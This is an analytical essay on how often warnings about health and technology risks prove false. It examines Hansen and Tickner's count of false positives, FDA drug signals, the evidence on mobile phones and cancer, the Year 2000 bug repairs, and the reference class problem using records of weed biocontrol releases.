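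The critics were also a small group. Of the 88 entries, 34 cite publications of the American Council on Science and Health, an organisation that campaigns against what it considers unfounded health fears. According to its introduction, the council's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (2004) covers scares that had attracted wide attention and reached some kind of closure, and leaves out current ones such as breast implants. It also includes small risks that people had exaggerated. The council concluded from this collection that such panics are almost never based on good evidence, but that conclusion was bound to follow because it had collected only scares it considered unfounded.

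Exaggerated risks make any count difficult. Someone who predicts 100,000 deaths from a chemical that kills ten people has not raised a false alarm, because the harm was real, but an official who predicts ten deaths from a chemical that kills 100,000 has given a failed assurance. Counting this way treats people who overstate a danger more leniently than people who understate it. A fairer count would record how much harm each warning predicted, but none of these studies did so.

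Counting only alarms that led to regulation also leaves out some of the clearest false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, based on a study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be connected with autism. Large studies found no connection, and in 2004 most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. By then, many British parents had refused the vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending it, so Hansen and Tickner class the scare as an unregulated alarm. That suits their question of whether precaution leads governments to regulate too much, but an estimate of how often alarms are false would have to include the MMR scare.

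Later research also failed to support at least three other alarms in that group: that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, that spermicides cause birth defects, and that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin causes birth defects. Bendectin's maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Other alarms in the group were correct. For example, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths.

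The next table counts the 88 cases again under looser rules. Every row after the first leaves out the six trade-offs, because they involve harm on both sides. From the third row on, each row keeps the cases in the row above and adds more.

| Rule | False | Real | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition, out of all 88 | 4 | not counted | 5% |
| Only cases they judged either false or real | 4 | 28 | 13% |
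| Add the four unregulated alarms that research did not support | 8 | 28 | 22% |
| Add all 11 unregulated alarms | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Add the seven "too narrow" cases as false | 22 | 28 | 44% |
| Split the 32 undecided cases evenly | 38 | 44 | 46% |

The "too narrow" cases are included because a warning about a specific harm can be false even if the technology causes some other harm. If second-hand smoke did not cause breast cancer, the alarm about breast cancer would be false, although the smoke does cause lung cancer. But adding all seven overstates the number of false alarms, since one of them is the Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor core did melt. The 22% is probably the most defensible figure, because it adds only alarms that somebody has investigated. It is still a share of the cases that critics chose to complain about, not of all alarms.

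The 4 out of 88 figure suggests that strong examples of false alarms are scarce. The critics had decades of regulation to search and good reason to present the worst examples, yet almost a third of the cases they presented involved a harm that Hansen and colleagues consider real.

Confirmed false alarms may also be scarce because showing that something is harmless takes years of research, and companies have little reason to pay for it once a product is off the market. If a government bans a food dye and manufacturers switch to another, nobody may ever collect enough evidence to clear the old one. Hansen and Tickner found only two false alarms about technologies, saccharin and food irradiation, and mention that both are often described as among the most thoroughly tested hazards ever. We would expect this if confirming a false alarm depends on continued testing.

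### Disagreements about individual cases

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) called it an excellent idea to count how often precaution treats a non-problem as a problem, but thought that Hansen and colleagues had done it badly. In his view, they labelled many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. He said they also counted an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. Cox argued that such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false positives.

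The criteria in the 2013 chapter seem uneven. The researchers counted a case as false only if they had high confidence that the harm was absent, but they counted it as real if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, with no stated level of confidence. A chemical with a 50% chance of being harmless could therefore never count as false, but it could count as real if the researchers thought the evidence of a hazard was good enough.

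Hansen and Tickner partly concede the point. They accept that the sorting was somewhat subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but say they tried to make their method transparent enough for others to repeat. They remain confident that few of the alleged false positives are genuine. The 2013 list still classes the benzene found in Perrier mineral water and the dioxin at Times Beach, Missouri, as real risks. Cox probably had both cases in mind.

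The objection would have to be right about many cases to change the result much. If nine of the 28 "real" risks were actually undecided, the share of decided cases that were false alarms would rise from 13% to 17%. It would reach 41% only if later research showed that all nine were harmless.

Mazur's verdicts are also disputed. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false positives on their list to his book: chemical Mace, laundry detergents, the detergent ingredient nitrilotriacetic acid, mercury in fish, monosodium glutamate (MSG), pollution from mining taconite (an iron ore), and the cranberry scare of 1959. They accepted none of the seven as false positives. If they report his verdicts correctly, that is more than half of his 13 false alarms. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since nobody regulated Mace, for example. But Hansen and Tickner think the risks from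 mercury and MSG were real, and reclassifying just those two cases would lower Mazur's share of false alarms from 42% to 35%.

Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the standard of proof, as the fear that power lines cause leukaemia shows. The publisher's summary of Mazur's book gives this fear as an example of a claim that research does not support, while Hansen and Tickner class electromagnetic fields as undecided. Both judgements could be based on the same studies. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. A count that required that level of proof would find almost no false alarms, however many there were.

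### Warnings recorded in advance

A better count would start from a sampling frame, a complete list of cases that somebody fixed before looking at the outcomes. Two such lists of warnings exist, but neither contains quite the kind of public alarm that Mazur studied.

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish, every three months, possible new drug risks that it has noticed in reports of side effects. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) followed the 603 possible risks that the agency published from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had reached a decision on 413. It took action on 322 of these (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label, and closed the other 91 (22%) without action.

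If closing a signal without action means that the alarm was false, 22% of the decided signals were false. Another 190 were still open, so the share of all 603 signals could end up anywhere from 15% to 47%, depending on how many of those prove false. The 22% may not hold for the open signals, because slow decisions could well differ from quick ones.

FDA action is also weak evidence that a danger was real, because the agency may add a side effect to a label as a precaution. Dhodapkar and colleagues checked the signals from 2014 and 2015 against published research. They found relevant studies for 57 of the decided signals, and at least one study supported an action the agency had taken in only 17 of those cases. The other warnings may still be right, since many of the studies were reports on a few patients, but the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 22%. The agency also says that listing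 a signal does not mean it has concluded that the drug causes the harm. A signal is therefore a milder claim than most public alarms, and it comes from an organisation with unusually good access to the data.

The other list comes from conservation biology. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues held a horizon scan, an exercise in which experts try to identify little-noticed developments that could matter a great deal. They named 15 that might affect the world's wildlife. Ten years later Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, reviewed what had happened to each. Five, including microplastic pollution, had become widely important. Six had had a moderate effect, one a low effect, and three had not emerged.

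Counting the last two groups as misses gives 4 out of 15, or 27%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for scans of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. Not all the topics were dangers. The five successes included synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment, which could help wildlife as easily as harm it. The researchers who ran the scans also led the review, so they were judging their own predictions, and hindsight could easily have made a vague item look like a hit.

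## Were the alarms about mobile phones and the Year 2000 bug false?

Lists of false alarms often include two fears from the 1990s, that mobile phones cause brain tumours and that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. It is hard to judge whether either alarm was false. Billions of people now use mobile phones, and researchers have mostly not found the feared harm, but they disagree about how much evidence it takes to rule a harm out. The year 2000 began without widespread computer failures, but companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent them. The quiet start could mean that the danger was never there or that the repairs worked.

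### From a television interview to "possibly carcinogenic"

In January 1993, David Reynard said on the CNN talk show *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. He had sued the companies behind the phone, and a court later dismissed the case for lack of scientific evidence. His story alone was weak evidence that phones cause tumours. About 10 million Americans had mobile phones when he spoke, and roughly six people in 100,000 get a glioma, an often fatal brain tumour, each year. About 600 phone users a year would therefore have got one even if phones were harmless.

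Physics gave little reason to expect the harm. Phones communicate by radio waves, which, unlike X-rays, carry too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The waves do heat tissue, but a typical 3G phone warms the brain by only about 0.1 °C or less, according to *Non-ionizing radiation, part 2* (2013), a report by the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). IARC's experts thought radio waves probably also affect the body in ways that nobody had yet discovered, so the question needed studies of people.

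Those experts met in Lyon in May 2011 and classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). They relied mainly on two case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. The larger study, Interphone, covered 13 countries and included 2,708 people with glioma and 2,972 without it. Its results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that phone use was equally common in both groups, and for a rare disease a ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

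Regular phone users had an odds ratio for glioma of 0.81, which taken literally would mean that phones protected them. But the tenth of users who had spent the most time on calls, at least 1,640 hours (about half an hour a day for ten years), had an odds ratio of 1.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.89.

The working group thought the low figure probably came at least partly from who agreed to take part. Only 53% of the people without tumours did, compared with 64% of the patients. If half the population used phones, and 58.5% of phone users without tumours took part but only 47.5% of non-users without tumours, the average would match the observed 53%, and phone users would be over-represented among the people without tumours. If patients' willingness to take part had nothing to do with phones, this alone would turn a true ratio of 1 into 0.81. The same bias could hide a real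 risk among the heaviest users. But people with brain tumours may exaggerate their past phone use as they look for a cause, which would make phones seem to carry a risk that they don't.

Swedish researchers led by Lennart Hardell compared 1,148 people with glioma and 2,438 without. They found an odds ratio of 1.3 for mobile phone users and 2.5 for those with more than 2,000 hours of calls. More of the people they approached agreed to take part than in the other study, but they also relied on what people remembered. Neither study found a link with meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. The working group took this as evidence that faulty memory did not fully explain the glioma results, because people with a meningioma have a similar reason to blame their phones. It concluded that bias alone could not account for the findings and that "a causal interpretation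 was possible".

Other evidence was more reassuring. A study of Danish phone subscribers found no excess of glioma, although subscribing is a poor guide to who uses a phone and how much. Brain cancer rates had not risen steadily, but most of the figures ended in the early 2000s.

Group 2B describes the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many people will get it. Later research can make such a rating out of date, but it can hardly show that there was no such possibility in 2011, so the rating is hard to classify as a true or a false alarm. Reynard's claim that phones had caused a tumour could be a false alarm, and so could a headline that turns "possibly" into "phones cause cancer". In the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones among the alleged false alarms on which "the jury is still out".

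### What studies of people have found since

The WHO later commissioned reviews for a new assessment of radio waves. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 63 articles on people from 22 countries. A companion review by the same team (2025) covered 26 articles on less studied cancers. The table shows how common each tumour was among phone users compared with people who used phones rarely or never.

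| Tumour | Relative risk | 95% interval | Certainty that phones do not raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 1.01 | 0.89–1.13 | Moderate |
| Meningioma | 0.92 | 0.82–1.02 | Moderate |
| Acoustic neuroma (a tumour of the hearing nerve) | 1.03 | 0.85–1.24 | Moderate |
| Pituitary tumours | 0.81 | 0.61–1.06 | Moderate |
| Salivary gland tumours | 0.91 | 0.78–1.06 | Moderate |
| Brain tumours in children and young adults | 1.06 | 0.74–1.51 | Moderate |
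| Leukaemia | 0.99 | 0.91–1.07 | Low |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 0.99 | 0.92–1.06 | Low |
| Thyroid cancer | 1.05 | 0.88–1.26 | Low |

"Moderate" is the best grade that even excellent studies of this question could get. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, explain that the grading system came from medicine, where "high" certainty requires a controlled experiment. Nobody can randomly assign people to use phones for twenty years and wait for tumours. The "low" ratings for leukaemia, lymphoma and thyroid cancer, by contrast, reflect a shortage of studies, with only three to five for each.

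The 2024 review found no increase in the risk of glioma, meningioma or acoustic neuroma with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls. In the studies least prone to bias, people who had used phones for ten years or more had a relative risk of 0.95 for glioma (0.85 to 1.05).

Cancer registries provide a separate check. If phones greatly raised the risk of glioma, the disease would have become more common as nearly everyone got a phone. Karipidis and colleagues cite simulations showing that a relative risk above 1.5 after ten or more years of use is incompatible with the number of brain cancers recorded in several countries. When they left out the five studies in their review that had reported risks that large, the relative risk for long-term users fell to 0.95, and the remaining studies agreed closely.

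Removing only studies that found a high risk is bound to lower the average, so a critic could fairly call this selection on the outcome. But the main estimate of 1.01 does not depend on removing those studies, and neither does the result from the least biased studies, which the team chose based on the studies' methods.

Elwood and Karipidis report that glioma became slightly less common in New Zealand between 1995 and 2020 among people aged 10 to 69. They say this reasonably rules out a 15% increase in risk for all phone users, even if tumours take 20 years to develop. It equally rules out a risk 2.5 times as high among the 10% of people who use phones most, since that would also add 15% to the total. The Swedish study had found a ratio of 2.5 for its heaviest users, but if such users made up only 2% of the population, their extra tumours would add just 3% to the total, too few to detect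 this way. The registry data therefore rule out a large risk for ordinary users but not a substantial one for a small minority.

Some critics distrust the reviewers. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024), an article in Microwave News, a newsletter on non-ionising radiation, points out that many of the 2024 team have close ties to ICNIRP, the international commission whose exposure limits most countries use. Ken Karipidis is a member of ICNIRP. He and Mark Elwood disclose this in their overview, and also that they both worked on the cancer reviews it describes. Reviewers who help set the limits may be inclined to find them adequate, and so may their colleagues on the team. The registry figures are a useful check on this, because no reviewer chose which cases to count.

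Another objection is that the reviewers excluded too many studies. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* criticises a separate WHO review of oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage to cells, for apparently excluding about 99.5% of the relevant research. It contrasts this with a list of 367 papers kept by the researcher Henry Lai, of which 89% reported significant effects. But the 89% is affected by selection, as a list of failed assurances is, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. Excluding nearly all the papers does not solve this, because the result then depends heavily on the exclusion rules.

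### The rats

The strongest evidence for the alarm about phones comes from animals. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported "clear evidence" of cancer in male rats exposed to high levels of phone radiation. The tumours included malignant schwannomas of the heart, which grow from the cells that wrap around nerves. John Bucher, a senior scientist on the project, cautioned that the rats had received radiation over their whole bodies, at higher levels and for longer than people do (Fox News, *Cellphone health risks are focus of new government study*).

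*Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025), a review commissioned by the WHO, covered 52 studies. It rated the evidence that radio waves cause gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats as "high" certainty, a higher rating than any of the reassuring results on cancer in people received. The tumours for which IARC had found limited evidence in people in 2011 were glioma and acoustic neuroma, which is also a schwannoma. The review notes that applying the animal results to people is particularly complex, because nobody knows how radio waves would cause the tumours or which measure of dose matters.

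Elwood and Karipidis report heavy criticism of the animal review for emphasising isolated positive findings over many non-significant ones and for using different methods from its published protocol. An Italian team's earlier review of similar research reached a different conclusion, finding no direct association between radio waves and cancer in animals, as the team recalls in *A Systematic Review on the In Vivo Studies on Radiofrequency*.

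Researchers in Japan and Korea then partly repeated the American experiment. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, exposed male rats to radiofrequency radiation for over 18 hours a day for two years. The rats absorbed 4 watts per kilogram of body weight. Heart schwannomas developed in one of the 68 exposed rats, one of 70 rats kept in similar conditions without the radiation, and one of 70 in ordinary cages. The same three groups had one, no and two gliomas respectively. The Korean experiment, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity*, used the same protocol and also found no significant increase in tumours, according to ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer*. ARPANSA is Australia's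 radiation regulator and Karipidis's employer.

These results weaken the American finding, but the experiments were small. Suppose the radiation raised the rate of a tumour from zero to 5%. With no tumours in the unexposed rats, the difference would be statistically significant in a simple one-sided test only if at least five of the 68 exposed rats had the tumour. The Japanese experiment would have only about a 25% chance of detecting such an effect. If the Korean groups were the same size, pooling both experiments would raise that chance to about 82%. Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026) reports that combining the data was the original plan.

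It also reports that the Japanese team dropped a planned group of rats at 6 watts per kilogram, the highest level in the American experiment. Imaida and colleagues explain that they chose 4 watts per kilogram because the higher level had raised the rats' body temperature, which might itself affect tumours. If heat caused the American tumours, they are weak evidence of a risk to phone users, because phones barely warm the body. But three critics of the design, quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026), argue that using a single exposure level "eliminated the possibility of detecting a positive trend". Detecting a trend does require several levels, but the experiments could still have found a large effect at the level they used.

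### How official bodies have put it

Agencies have described much the same evidence in very different words. The French health agency ANSES reviewed research published between 2013 and 2024 and decided in 2025 that it could not conclude whether radio waves cause cancer in the brain, the blood or several other parts of the body. ARPANSA's *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026) explains that this is the lowest of ANSES's risk categories, and criticises the wording for suggesting large uncertainties even for well-studied cancers. The category covers both cancers for which many good studies found no link and cancers that hardly anyone has studied, so a count of false alarms based on official conclusions would have to leave both undecided.

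In January 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced a study of phone radiation. The FDA, which is part of HHS, took down pages that called phones safe, according to Newsmax's *HHS to Launch Study on Cellphone Radiation Health Risks* (2026). The National Cancer Institute, also part of HHS, still said that the evidence suggests phones do not cause cancer. In September HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence of health effects.

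The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., chaired Children's Health Defense until 2023. The campaign group has filed comments about the dangers of wireless radiation. Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. 'Very Concerned' About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026) reports that the US communications regulator had received thousands of comments from people worried about the radiation, many of them written from the group's template. A public call for evidence is likely to attract similar replies, since people who have used phones for decades without illness have little reason to write in. The inquiry and the missing web pages are not evidence of harm, but new research from the inquiry could be.

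IARC may also revisit its rating. Microwave News (2024) reports that an advisory group recommended a new evaluation of radio waves as a high priority and thought it should be ready within five years, by 2029. The group can only recommend, and IARC issued no new rating after an earlier group gave radio waves the same priority for 2020 to 2024. In July, IARC (2026) announced a meeting for October 2027, but it is about lead and cadmium.

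### Scoring the phone alarm

Whether the alarms were false depends on the standard of proof and, for phones, on which claim is meant. Under a loose standard, an alarm is false if the best evidence points clearly against the harm. A strict standard also requires major reviewers to agree, with high confidence, that the harm is absent. Hansen and Tickner's rule is close to the strict standard.

| Claim | Loose standard | Strict standard |
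|---|---|---|
| Ten years of ordinary phone use raises the risk of glioma by half or more | False | False |
| Phone use raises the risk of glioma slightly, or only for a few very heavy users | False | Undecided |
| Phone use causes leukaemia, lymphoma or thyroid cancer | False, on thin evidence | Undecided |

The strict verdict on the small risk may never change, because studies of people cannot reach "high" certainty under the WHO's grading system and no study can rule out effects of every size. The upper end of the interval for glioma, 1.13, would mean less than one extra case a year per 100,000 phone users. The loose verdict therefore seems more sensible for the fear Reynard raised, that ordinary phone use causes brain tumours, although it should be provisional while the dispute over the rats continues.

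The phones have also changed. Reynard's claim concerned analogue phones, which exposed the brain to more radiation than the digital phones that replaced them. IARC reported that 3G phones cut the brain's exposure by nearly a factor of 100 compared with the common digital phones of the 1990s. If analogue phones had been slightly dangerous, the danger would have shrunk without anyone proving it existed. Studies of long-term users include some people who started early, so they would probably have detected a large risk. But few people used analogue phones heavily, so the studies could have missed a small one.

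### What the Year 2000 repairs prevented

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by recording years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. A program that calculated how long someone had been employed from 1970 to 2000 could get minus 70 years. By the late 1990s, people warned that such errors would disable old accounting systems and anything with a chip in it, including lifts and air navigation. Some expected the end of modern society and stored water and canned food.

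The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger in print before 1 January 2000. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates that preparations cost A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He suspects the Australian total is too high, since the federal government's programme cost only A$544 million. In the first hour of 2000, he writes, the worst failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

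Other failures did more damage. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The bug had also caused trouble earlier. In surveys before the date, over 70% of companies said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, according to a US government report that Quiggin quotes, although the public had heard about almost none of them. Chris Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* wrote that nearly every sector in New Zealand's readiness surveys had reported being hit. These reports show that the bug was real, although a columnist in *The Australian* implied in 2015 that it had been a hoax, as the blogger Bowen (2015) noted.

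They also support Quiggin's main argument. If most companies had glitches and nobody outside noticed, the companies must have been able to repair them quickly. He thinks most organisations should have fixed things as they broke, and that only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop needed thorough preparation. He accepts that the advance repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted.

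His best evidence is a comparison between countries. English-speaking countries prepared intensively, but Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet computers kept working in Italy and the rest of Europe, and in unprepared small businesses and schools in countries that had spent heavily.

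Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared countries were less technologically advanced. Quiggin answers that this might be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries still using old systems should have suffered most, since old code caused the problem.

A better reply is that these countries benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Much of the world ran the same operating systems and business software, so when an American company corrected its product, Italian customers could install the new version. Quiggin objects that this does not fit the official account, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia should not have waited for others to do the work. His objection defeats the case for checking every lift and vending machine, but it does not show that correcting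 the shared software was unnecessary, because the United States could not have relied on American repairs as Australia perhaps could.

Italy also prepared for the Year 2000 bug, but by Quiggin's own account it worked only on critical systems and did less there than most advocates of preparation wanted. Comparing Italy with Australia therefore suggests that Australia's extra spending achieved very little. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

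### Scoring a warning that people acted on

How much a quiet outcome counts against a warning depends on what people did in response. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the bug would have caused serious disruption without repairs at 50%. If the Australian repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it, a quiet new year in Australia was very likely whether or not the danger was real, so it lowers that probability only to about 49%. If a country made almost no repairs and had only a 10% chance of escaping a real danger, a quiet new year there lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. But if corrected software from abroad raised that country's chance of escaping to 70%, the probability falls only to about 41%. The dispute over Italy is largely about which of the last two cases Italy more closely resembled.

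Quiggin also argues from what happened in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without more repairs. This is good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence for zero failures, because seeing none is quite possible even when three are expected, and in that case five or six would be expected in 2000. Some of the repairs were also already in place in 1999.

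Organisations could test directly for the Year 2000 bug by copying an unrepaired system, setting the copy's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. Quiggin's *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005) dismisses as anecdotes the reports that such tests had revealed all sorts of weaknesses. Published results from a random sample of unrepaired systems would have settled much of the argument, but the only official account of the Australian programme was a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits.

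Quiggin thinks incentives explain both the spending and the lack of interest in evaluating it. A manager who advised against repairs would gain little if nothing happened, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything failed. Recommending complete repairs was safe, because people could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes doubts inside Australia's Treasury as well, which had little effect on the spending.

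The Year 2000 alarm combined several claims that should be judged separately. The warning that old programs would mishandle dates was correct. The warning that lifts, vehicles and other everyday equipment would fail on a large scale was false, because little of it failed even where hardly anyone had checked it. Under a strict standard, it is undecided whether the economy would have suffered serious damage if nothing had been repaired. Under a looser standard, the predicted catastrophe was probably a false alarm, since the failures that did happen were mostly small and quickly repaired.

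Warnings that people act on can distort any count of false alarms. Suppose that 60 of 100 alarms are real and 40 are false, and that people act on half of each kind. If acting on a real alarm always prevents the harm, harm follows only 30 alarms. Someone who calls every alarm without visible harm false will count 70 false alarms instead of 40. Someone who assumes that action always prevented a real harm will count only 20.

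It is easier to judge whether an alarm was false when some of the harm appears before the action takes effect. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before governments agreed to cut CFCs, so hardly anyone now claims that the treaty solved an imaginary problem. Most of the Year 2000 repairs were finished before a fixed deadline, so the main evidence of what would have happened without them comes from Italy, the small businesses and the early glitches.

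## How should the reference class be defined?

Anyone who judges a new safety assurance by the record of old ones has to decide which old ones resemble it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every new case belongs to many groups, and those groups usually have different failure rates. For example, agents released to control weeds attacked some other plant in 13.1% of cases, while about 3% of American medicines left the market for safety reasons and one power reactor in about 130 melted down.

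The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and sues. Most American courts will let a jury hear such a case if the exposure at least doubled her risk, so her risk before the spill matters. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the company points out that she smokes. Suppose her risk after the spill was 3 in 1,000. The spill tripled her risk if it was 1 in 1,000 before, as in her lawyer's group, but raised it by only a fifth if it was 2.5 in 1,000, as among smokers. Using every known fact about her would avoid the dispute, but the group would then contain only her and provide no statistics.

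The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, advised in 1949 using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) also recommends narrowing a class only by features that make a difference to the outcome. In one of its examples, a New York court had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried on seven earlier undetected trips. The estimate came from the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. The smuggler was also a toll collector on a bridge, but there was no reason to think this affected how much he carried.

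Weed agents that become abundant apparently attack other plants about as often as those that don't, although a more common insect might be expected to spill over more. Hinz and colleagues found attacks after 46 of the 336 releases in which the agent became abundant (14%) and 39 of the 316 in which it stayed moderate or scarce (12%). Splitting the record by abundance would roughly halve the data in each reference class and add almost no information.

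Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem remains even when probability is not defined as a share of some class. Someone who defines it as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which records should guide the belief. Hájek allows that some definitions avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The chance that an insect does harm given that it is a weed agent and the chance given that it passed certain tests are then both genuine, and neither is "the" chance. He concedes that people still have to choose which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that, in predictions for individuals, the hard question is which objective facts should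 constrain a person's beliefs.

### One insect in three classes

Suppose researchers want to release a leaf-eating beetle to control a weed. They have tested it on a range of plants and assure the regulator that it will harm only the weed.

The widest class is all new technologies. Nobody has counted how often assurances about them fail, so there is no rate to use. Even a complete count would not help much, because it would average cases as different as beetles, bridges, sweeteners and aircraft.

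Biological control is a closer match, but the world catalogue of releases, *Biological Control of Weeds* (Winston, Day and colleagues, 2020), leaves out predators such as the cane toad. Using this catalogue instead of a count of all biological control gives the 13.1% figure for any attack on a plant other than the target weed, and 3.9% for an attack that can last without that weed.

Weed agents that passed host tests are an even closer match. The best available stand-in for them is agents first released between 1991 and 2008, after host tests had improved. For these agents, the two rates drop to 9.9% and 1%.

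Even 9.9% probably overstates how often the assurances failed. Hinz and colleagues judged that 70% of the attacks in that period were predictable from information available before the release, up from 33% between 1961 and 1990. If researchers warned the regulator that a beetle would feed on a certain shrub, and the regulator accepted this, the feeding does not mean the assurance failed. Counting only the unpredictable attacks would lower the rate to roughly 3%.

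Narrowing the reference class can also raise the rate. Hinz and colleagues list 67 agents that spread to other countries on their own or by accident, and 14 of them (20.9%) attacked other plants there. Testers had often chosen which plants to test with a different country in mind. The gap between 20.9% and 13.1% may partly be chance, but the estimate for a beetle released near a border should perhaps start from the higher figure. The local flora matters as well. North America has had more attacks than expected from its number of agents, and Hinz and colleagues think this is because many native plants there belong to the same genus as the weeds.

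### The price of narrowing

Each feature added to the definition of the reference class makes the remaining cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. The drawback of having fewer cases is easiest to see when none of them failed.

Suppose the true failure rate is p, and that n cases are independent of one another. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time, so

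(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no failure | Upper limit by the rule (3/n) | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 27% | 24% |
| 14 | 21% | 19% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty beetles without an accident therefore can't, on their own, rule out a failure rate of almost 10%, though they don't show that such a rate is likely. Someone who promises a risk of one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 cases without an accident to support that promise from the record.

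The first two rows describe real classes. Hinz and colleagues found no recorded attacks by the 14 agents released in South America or the 11 released in Eurasia. For someone planning a release in Argentina, the South American record is weak evidence that the continent is safer than the rest of the world, because 14 agents would have a 14% chance of no recorded attacks even if the true rate there were the worldwide 13.1%. The worldwide class is a less exact match, but it has 457 agents, so its rate is fairly well known, at between 10% and 17%.

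Cheng proposes treating this trade-off as a problem statisticians already know how to handle. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against their hours of study to predict the grades of new students. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A curve that passes through almost every point also fits the accidents of that particular group, so it predicts new students' grades badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Cheng argues that a very narrow reference class overfits in the same way, while a very broad one is like a straight line that misses a bend.

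Statisticians have formulas that score models on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. The Akaike Information Criterion is twice the number of quantities estimated from the data, minus twice the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better.

The criterion can be applied to the 457 weed agents. Of the 416 insects, 59 attacked other plants. Of the other 41 agents, which were fungi, mites and nematode worms, one fungus did. A single failure rate for all the agents scores 357.4, while separate rates for insects (14.2%) and the rest (2.4%) score 353.1, so the criterion favours splitting the class. Splitting barely changes the estimate for the beetle, from 13.1% to 14.2%, but it would cut the estimate for a fungus by more than four-fifths.

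A penalty for complexity does not correct for choosing the groups after looking at the results, and whoever puts fungi, mites and worms together has already seen that only one of them did harm. Hinz and colleagues compared the fungi, the mites and several orders of insects as separate groups and found no significant difference. Franklin considers the criterion respectable but only one of several options, and arguably one with weak theoretical foundations. Nobody knows how to find the best class of all, and Cheng himself claims only that a court can use such formulas to decide which of two proposed classes is better.

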